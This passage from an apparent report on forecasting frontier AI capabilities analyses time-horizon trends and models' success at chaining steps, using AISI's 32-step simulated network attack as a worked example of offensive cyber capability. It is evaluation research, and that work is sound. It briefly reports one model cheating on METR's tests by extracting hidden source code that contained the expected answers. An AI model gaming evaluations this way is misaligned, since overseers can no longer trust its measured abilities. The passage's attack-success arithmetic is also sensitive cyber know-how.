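Reinforcement learning has made it harder to convert loss into a forecast of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary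 of Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite having a lower loss than o3, so a forecaster who knew only the loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

### Deriving the time horizon

Many forecasters now extend the trend in time horizon, which is measured directly on tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in its current form. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

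METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. The model then attempts each task several times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fit gives two numbers for each model. When t = h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls away on longer tasks. To find the length t_q at which the model succeeds with some other probability q, one solves for t:

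log₂ t_q = log₂ h − (1/β) · ln(q / (1 − q))

For q = 0.8, the last logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. If the curve still held for very short tasks, the model's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

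The last step compares models. METR plots log₂ h against release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to exponential growth:

h(T) = h₀ · 2^((T − T₀)/d)

If the horizon is h₀ at date T₀ and has doubling time d, it reaches a target h* after a further d · log₂(h*/h₀). h₀ depends on the required success rate, so the forecast date does too. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated that tasks models now complete with 50% success would be completed with 80% success after two doublings. At seven months per doubling, requiring 80% instead of 50% moves the forecast date back by 14 months.

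A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster. That success rate is an average, and results on individual tasks can differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry a hundred times gains a lot on the mixed tasks but probably little on those where the model always fails.

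Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, formally define the horizon as the inverse of a model's success curve over a given distribution of tasks. The same model has a different horizon on a different distribution. They also point out that METR's method does not use release dates to estimate any model's horizon, so it did not build in the exponential growth.

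Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. METR had assumed that it does, but a reanalysis of its 228 tasks and 26 models let difficulty vary more flexibly with the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If nothing else changes, a forecaster who measures a fast doubling time between 2 and 30 minutes and applies it to longer tasks will predict success on those tasks too early.

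### METR's estimates

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. If the trend continues, models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

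They trusted the rate of growth more than any single horizon. If a test contains unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) checked this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every four months it would move a forecast date by about five months.

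METR's newer estimates show faster growth among recent models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89. METR attributed the difference mainly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and staff or experts estimated the rest.

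The choice of tasks had a larger effect when Kwa and colleagues measured the horizon on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks, which would make the growth look faster than it was. A doubling time measured on one set of software tasks may therefore not apply to another.

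METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different absolute levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster can therefore sometimes use a growth rate from another domain, but needs to measure the starting point in the domain itself. If models' time horizon in some field were a hundred times shorter than in software, that field would be 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at four months per doubling.

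Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern for "messiness", their term for 16 features that are common in real work but absent from tests, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This supports extending the trend to somewhat messier software work, though from a lower starting level. However, a program could score even the messiest tasks in their set.

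*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth continued on tasks with automatic scoring and that models were weaker on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The trend therefore still holds on the kinds of task that developers can most easily use for reinforcement learning.

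### Cyber horizons

Forecasting break-ins requires horizons measured on cybersecurity tasks. Peters made an early estimate in June 2025, finding a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. Peters gave each model a single attempt per task and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate human times. All of the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

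Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured AI offensive cyber capabilities using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of about three hours.

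Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's three hours aren't comparable, because the studies used different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, although their recent doubling times are similar. Drawing a line from one to the other would wrongly imply five doublings in well under a year, or one every two months or less, which is faster than either study found.

The computing budget also changes the level. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) a model may use. When Lyptus raised the cap from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. A forecaster who compared an old model at two million tokens with a new one at ten million would mistake the gain from the larger budget for improvement in the models.

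### AISI's series

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' 80% time horizons on a suite of narrow tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Task lengths are based on experts' measured times for just over a third of the tasks and on expert estimates for the rest. Every model has the same fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

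In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed far above either trend. AISI said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

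Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in this set-up. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times longer, which is 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). At eight months per doubling, the horizon would take about 39 months to reach eight hours, getting there at the end of 2028. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take about 23 months, until late summer 2027. Three months of new data therefore moved the forecast 16 months earlier.

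The same step takes 14 to 48 months at other published rates. This section includes the software rates only to show how much the estimate depends on the choice of trend.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | Software | 207 days | 33 months |
| METR, since 2023 | Software | 131 days | 21 months |
| METR, since 2024 | Software | 89 days | 14 months |
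| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 48 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 28 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 39 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 23 months |

Models were completing the eight-hour tasks by spring 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

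Six tasks are too few to show that the 80% horizon had reached eight hours, and so had doubled about every six weeks. A model that could complete 80% of all the eight-hour cyber tasks AISI might have written would complete all six about a quarter of the time, since 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. At the 95% confidence level, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. Running each task more often doesn't help much, because it only shows how reliable the model is on those six tasks. AISI also had few human completion times for these tasks, so some may take people less than eight hours.

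The horizon estimate has no firm upper limit either. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures to show where success declines, and Mythos Preview did not fail on the longest tasks. Its 80% horizon could be somewhat below eight hours or far above 12.

The results are still strong evidence that the trend broke. At 4.7 months per doubling, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon should have grown to about 45 minutes in seven months. If the slope from METR's software tasks applies, a model with a 45-minute horizon would succeed at roughly one eight-hour task in three. Its chance of completing six out of six would be about 1 in 600 if the tasks were independent. They aren't fully independent, and the slope for cyber tasks may differ, but neither problem seems big enough to reconcile the forecast with the results.

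AISI had tested whether the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the eight-hour horizon 20 to 25 months after Sonnet 4.5. This range reflects uncertainty about the past trend, so a forecaster who used it as the range for the future date would have been far too confident.

AISI's recent doubling time is close to those from METR and Lyptus. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time on software tasks has been 4.2 months since late 2024, and Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is not much longer. The agreement makes an error specific to one test less likely. But the three estimates aren't independent, because the groups used similar methods on much the same series of models, and a change in how companies train models would affect all three.

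### What breaks a trend

When models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure their ability precisely. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so such a measurement can't distinguish a model that is on trend from one a year ahead of it. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours from its 228-task suite are unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. It judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on additional information from Anthropic.

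Without its token cap, AISI can't calculate a horizon because success rates become too high. But the capped series understates what an attacker with more money could get from the same model. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, including the 32-step network attack, and performance was probably still rising at that limit. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the capped series may also understate the rate of progress.

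Cheating can make a measurement just as uncertain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same software set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 19 months of progress at the recent doubling rate in METR's data.

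A new training method can change the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of general capability to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A forecaster who averages over the years before and after such a change gets a doubling time that describes neither period, which is why estimates based on data since 2019 show much slower growth than those based on data since 2024.

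The trend in training loss can also change, despite its smooth history. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reads the same data as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens could also have affected the figures.

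Forecasters disagree about what caused the latest break in the trend, which matters for predicting what comes next. METR investigators found that progress at Anthropic between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous 12 months. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the investigators attribute most of the continuing speed to AI doing AI research, but the public version of their report omits their reasons. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

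A forecaster should extend Anthropic's new, steeper line if nostalgebraist is right. If the METR investigators are right, the line may keep getting steeper, because better models would speed up the research that produces their successors. A single doubling of the pace fits both explanations. Further acceleration without another new training method would favour the investigators' explanation. A steady pace over the next year would favour nostalgebraist's, although the pace could also stay steady because new ideas are getting harder to find.

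### Compute and algorithmic progress

Some forecasters extend trends as a function of compute rather than time because they think chips and power are easier to count than ideas. Scaling laws make this approach appealing because they relate loss to the size of a training run. But each law describes one training method, and a better method gives a lower loss for the same compute.

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

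effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. A developer who makes training three times as efficient gains as much as one who triples the computing. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add, if one measures growth in logarithms. Let c be the growth rate of compute and a that of efficiency. For algorithms alone to double overall progress, efficiency has to grow at a new rate a′ such that

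c + a′ = 2(c + a), so a′/a = 2 + c/a

Cotra estimates that for capabilities at Anthropic to advance twice as fast, algorithmic progress would have had to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The low end corresponds to compute having previously contributed half as much as algorithms, and the high end to the two having contributed equally.

Kaplan gives algorithms more weight than many outsiders had. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) highlights Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that because Kaplan said "most", the strongest models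 could have used more.

Compute still matters because researchers need it to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But the size of the final training run is a poor guide to what the model can do. This undermines claims that a developer cannot have some dangerous capability until it can afford a training run of a certain size. The required size falls every time someone finds a more efficient method, and a forecaster who counts only chips will miss this.

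## Judging whether a model can combine skills it already has

Many dangerous tasks are long chains of fairly ordinary steps. To take over a company network, an attacker has to map it, get into one machine, find passwords, use them on other machines, and repeat much of this deeper in the network. Security exercises teach all of these skills separately. If a forecaster finds that a model has practised every part of a task, they only have to judge whether it can combine them.

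According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even its expert-level single-task tests measure specific skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. To measure this chaining, AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. Models got halfway through it before any model finished, so a forecaster needs a way to predict success on the whole from scores on the parts.

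### Three abilities that share a name

Researchers use "composition" for three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The first is combining known skills in new pairs. The second, called length generalization, is completing longer chains of steps than any in training. The third is combining facts without writing out the steps in between.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses the number game Countdown to test new pairings and longer chains separately. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 4, 3, 2 and 2, one can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. If a model has trained on puzzles with three or four numbers, puzzles with five numbers test it on longer chains. To test new pairings, the researchers keep the puzzle size the same but remove every solution of a certain form, such as A ÷ B + C, from the training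 data.

SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018) is an early test of both abilities. A model has to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a list of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on it. The models got 69% and 78% right on the part of SCAN that tests "turn left" in new combinations, but only 12% and 18% on the part that tests longer sequences. This may be partly because long examples are scarce. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that in fields such as theorem proving, the number of available problems drops rapidly as problem length increases.

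Press and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 models on questions that require combining two facts. Models of all sizes got about 40% of the questions wrong even when they knew both facts. Press and colleagues called this shortfall the compositionality gap, and it narrowed when the models wrote out the intermediate question and its answer. Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on problems with many dependent calculations, such as long multiplication, fell as the number of calculations grew.

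Writing out the steps still made a large difference in 2025. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add the numbers for certain words. Without written steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small models to join two steps without writing anything down. Success depended on how many training examples had shown that two inputs lead to the same intermediate result. With no such examples, accuracy stayed at chance however long training continued.

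A model's ability to combine skills or facts without writing out the steps matters least for most forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because AI agents normally write out their reasoning and keep notes. It could still matter if a model has to notice that two distant facts are related before it can write anything about them.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about longer chains concerns reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the chain without adding a new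 rule.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, allowing 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

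Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the tests had caused the failures. Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing some puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may stay with whom, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also blamed limits on output, since some models had written that the pattern continued and that they would stop to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

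Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but kept their conclusion. Models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of space. Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens per move puts the space limit at 12 or 13 disks.

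Later tests support one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which also tested up to eight disks, concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of steps alone is a poor measure of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models fail at different lengths on different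 puzzles, and get further on those with a repetitive solution.

Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in how the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures by themselves. They excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning. An attacker would let the model use tools, so a claim that a model cannot do something has to hold when it has tools too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by having several model calls vote on each move. With voting, a single call did not need an error rate anywhere near one in a million.

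### Longer routes and joined problems

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of novelty that often occur together in practice. Models asked to find the shortest path on a map did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer routes. More computing during testing raised scores in general but did not fix those failures. A forecaster who sees a model succeed on one new practice network after another has evidence that it can handle new networks, but should be careful about applying that evidence to an attack several times as long.

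Xiao and Zhao (2025), in *From A and B to A+B*, tested 14 models on mathematics problems that they made by logically linking two existing ones. Joining the problems could significantly reduce scores even though the mathematics stayed the same. A lower score does not by itself show that a model has trouble combining, since it now has two chances to make a mistake. One should compare the result with what the separate scores predict:

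composition shortfall = p(A) · p(B) − p(A and B joined)

If a model solves 90% of each of two kinds of problem, one would expect it to solve about 81% of problems that combine both. A score of 80% on the combined problems would then show that the model has almost no difficulty combining the two skills, while 60% would show a lot of difficulty. The same comparison works for longer chains of skills, and a cyber evaluator could make it by testing two attack steps separately and then together.

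### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to train models for long jobs, so its effect on how well models combine skills matters for forecasts. Park and colleagues used it to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. They then tested the models on new puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The models solved at least 94% of four-number puzzles, 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles, and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. They could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, but their success rate fell quickly with each added number.

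The smallest model also learned to use solution forms that the researchers had removed from its training. Before that training, it could write expressions of those forms but almost never did so for the puzzles they solve, so it had to learn when to use them. Models also produced most of the new five-number forms at least once long before they produced them reliably. A single success is enough for an attacker who can easily check which attempts worked.

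Some combinations were harder than others of the same size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it divided one two-number expression by another, but 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. In the second case, the model has to commit to the division before it has worked out the three-number expression. If attacks are similar, the hardest to assemble would be those in which an early choice becomes useful only many steps later.

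In Tong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend the limits set by the training data. The two results may be compatible, since Park and colleagues tested only one or two numbers beyond training and saw a steep decline. Fu and Liu also found larger gains on lengths closer to those in training.

Two other studies appear to support opposite advice for developers. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model has to learn the basic skills before it can learn to combine them. The researchers invented thousands of biographies, so that no model could have seen the facts before, and asked questions that needed one fact from training and another from the prompt. Fine-tuning a model directly on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar patterns, 76% on new sequences of familiar relations,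 and 18% when a question involved a relation left out of the training questions. The 76% is a fairer measure of recombination than the 18% that is often highlighted, because the lower score also reflects the missing relation. Fine-tuning on the two skills separately gave only 24% to 35%. However, reinforcement learning then greatly improved the model trained on the separate skills and barely improved the one trained directly on the combined questions. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well.

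He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that training on parts transfers poorly to whole tasks. They trained models either on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both, but training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences. The difference was largest when a calculation split into branches and later merged their results. In those cases, models trained only on single operations got nearly all of the single operations right but almost none of the long tasks.

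These findings are consistent because the reinforcement learning in Cheng and colleagues' experiment used combined questions. A model seems to need the basic skills first and then practice at combining them. A forecaster should therefore try to find out whether a developer trains models on complete attacks or only on separate exercises. If it trains them on complete attacks, an attack of similar length on a new network may not require the model to generalize by composition.

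### Do results from small models carry over?

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those in dangerous-capability forecasts, so the lengths at which they failed are almost useless for predicting where a frontier model will fail. Even frontier models released within a few months of each other differ widely. When Sinha and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, GPT-5 could sum 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

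The patterns are more likely to carry over than the lengths. A study by He and colleagues found the advantage of practising whole tasks in three model families, and saw early signs of it in tests where models call software tools. But new training methods can remove a pattern too. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more mistakes of its own. This happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters, but not in reasoning models, some of which were much smaller.

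The small experiments are also hard to repeat on frontier models, because outsiders cannot confirm that a combination was missing from the training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, warn that supposedly unseen combinations can leak into training even when researchers divide the data themselves. If a frontier model passes such a test, it may already have been trained on the combination.

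### The arithmetic of 32 steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model succeeds at each one with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. With 32 steps, 95% success per step gives about a 19% chance of finishing, and 99% gives about 72%. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

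H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing a chain of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chain can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look small on a test of single steps, although it lets the model handle chains ten times as long. If this formula held for the adding task, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%.

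The formula assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake. Suppose it gets up to three tries at each step, and after a failed try it notices the error with probability d. Its success rate per step is then

p(1 + q + q²), where q = (1 − p)d

| Success per try | Tries per step | Errors noticed | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | n/a | 0.08% |
| 95% | 1 | n/a | 19% |
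| 99% | 1 | n/a | 72% |
| 80% | 3 | Half | 2% |
| 80% | 3 | 90% | 38% |
| 80% | 3 | All | 77% |

A model that has 80% accuracy per step, reliably detects its errors, and can retry each step twice is more likely to complete 32 steps than a model with 99% accuracy and no retries. The two retries raise its success rate per step from 80% to 99.2%. Developers may find it very hard to get the same improvement in raw accuracy. Most of the benefit disappears if the model misses half its mistakes, so a forecaster should look at how often a model notices them.

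The timing of error correction also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over complete answers barely increased the length of task a model could handle. The million-step solution used a vote on every move, so that a wrong move could be caught before it affected later ones. In a break-in, the model can often check a step against the target, for example by seeing whether a password works. But it can't undo some mistakes, such as crashing the machine or alerting a defender, so the one-try figures apply to steps that risk them.

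Independence can fail in several ways, and they do not all push the result in the same direction:

- Mistakes can lead to more mistakes, as in the experiment with planted errors. Success on the first few steps then gives too high an estimate for the later ones.
- Some steps may be much harder than others. If 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 30% of the time, the average is 97.7%, which suggests a 48% chance of finishing. The true chance is 29%.
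- A model may fail the same step for the same reason every time. If it lacks the skill, three tries are no better than one.
- Some attempts may go well from beginning to end because the model chose a good plan. If half the attempts have 100% success per step and half have 90%, the average is 95%, but the chance of finishing is 52% instead of 19%.

The last case helps an attacker, who can start over until an attempt begins well. A forecaster who assumes independence would underestimate this model by more than half.

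### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range allows a rough check of this arithmetic in a setting closer to a real attack. AISI reports that the simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections and that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and describes a set-up that condenses the record of earlier work so that models can keep going on very long runs.

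Each of the main models had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22 on average and finished 3 times. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at a later point in training, and it finished 6 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 because they were judging the early version. The results here fit that account, since GPT-5.5 also finished 3 times in AISI's later figures. (Digital Watch had earlier reported 2.)

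Scores on separate tasks would have been a poor guide to whether a model could finish the range. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. If all 32 steps had been that hard and the model had only one try at each, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. Most steps are presumably easier than an expert-level task, and 100 million tokens leave room for many retries. Other scores would have led to overestimates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-perfect results on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, but both often failed to finish the range.

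The average number of steps is more informative. If all steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first one the model could not complete, the average would be

p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

Here p includes any retries. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a p of about 95.3% and about a 22% chance of finishing each attempt. At that rate, it had a 9% chance of finishing none of its ten attempts. The first Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a p of 97.6% and a 46% chance of finishing, compared with the 30% that AISI observed. The simple model is roughly right but too optimistic in both cases, perhaps because some of the later steps are harder. With ten attempts per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

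Opus 4.6 never completed the range, but its average of 16 steps suggested that models were not far from doing so, because raising the success rate on each step by about three percentage points would be enough to finish most of the time. A forecaster who looked only at finished attacks might have concluded that models were much further away. The newer Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 98.4% per step. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that it was better than the first version, but either version would worry the owner of a similar network, because even a 30% chance per attempt gives an attacker a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

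These figures depend on models being able to recover easily from mistakes. The range had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. If a third mistake had ended the attempt, models with the same skills would probably have finished less often.

### When the parts predict the whole

Even without assuming independence, one can put limits on the chance of finishing. If pᵢ is the success rate at step i, then

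1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(finishing) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The chance of completing a chain of steps is at most the success rate of the weakest step, and at least 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. With 32 steps at 99% each, it is between 68% and 99%. At 95% each, it could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Scores on the individual steps are therefore enough for a confident "can" forecast only if the failure rates add up to very little.

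These limits hold only if testers measure each step as it occurs in the chain. Separate exercises usually start from a clean state, while a model mid-attack has to work with whatever its earlier steps left behind. He et al. give this as one reason training on parts transfers so poorly. Testers also have to count the links between steps as steps too, such as recognizing which of 50 files contains the password for the next machine.

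Forecasters can conclude that a model cannot complete a task if it always fails one unavoidable step. They need a separate score for each step to find this out, because an average hides the weakest one. If the model can do every step but fails too often for the limits to narrow the forecast much, testers can have it attempt chains of 4, 8 and 16 steps and compare the results with what the separate scores predict. If the shortfall stays small as the chains get longer, that is a good reason to extend the prediction to 32 steps. If the shortfall grows, forecasters need a test of the whole chain.

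## Judging whether skill carries over to domains the model was not trained on

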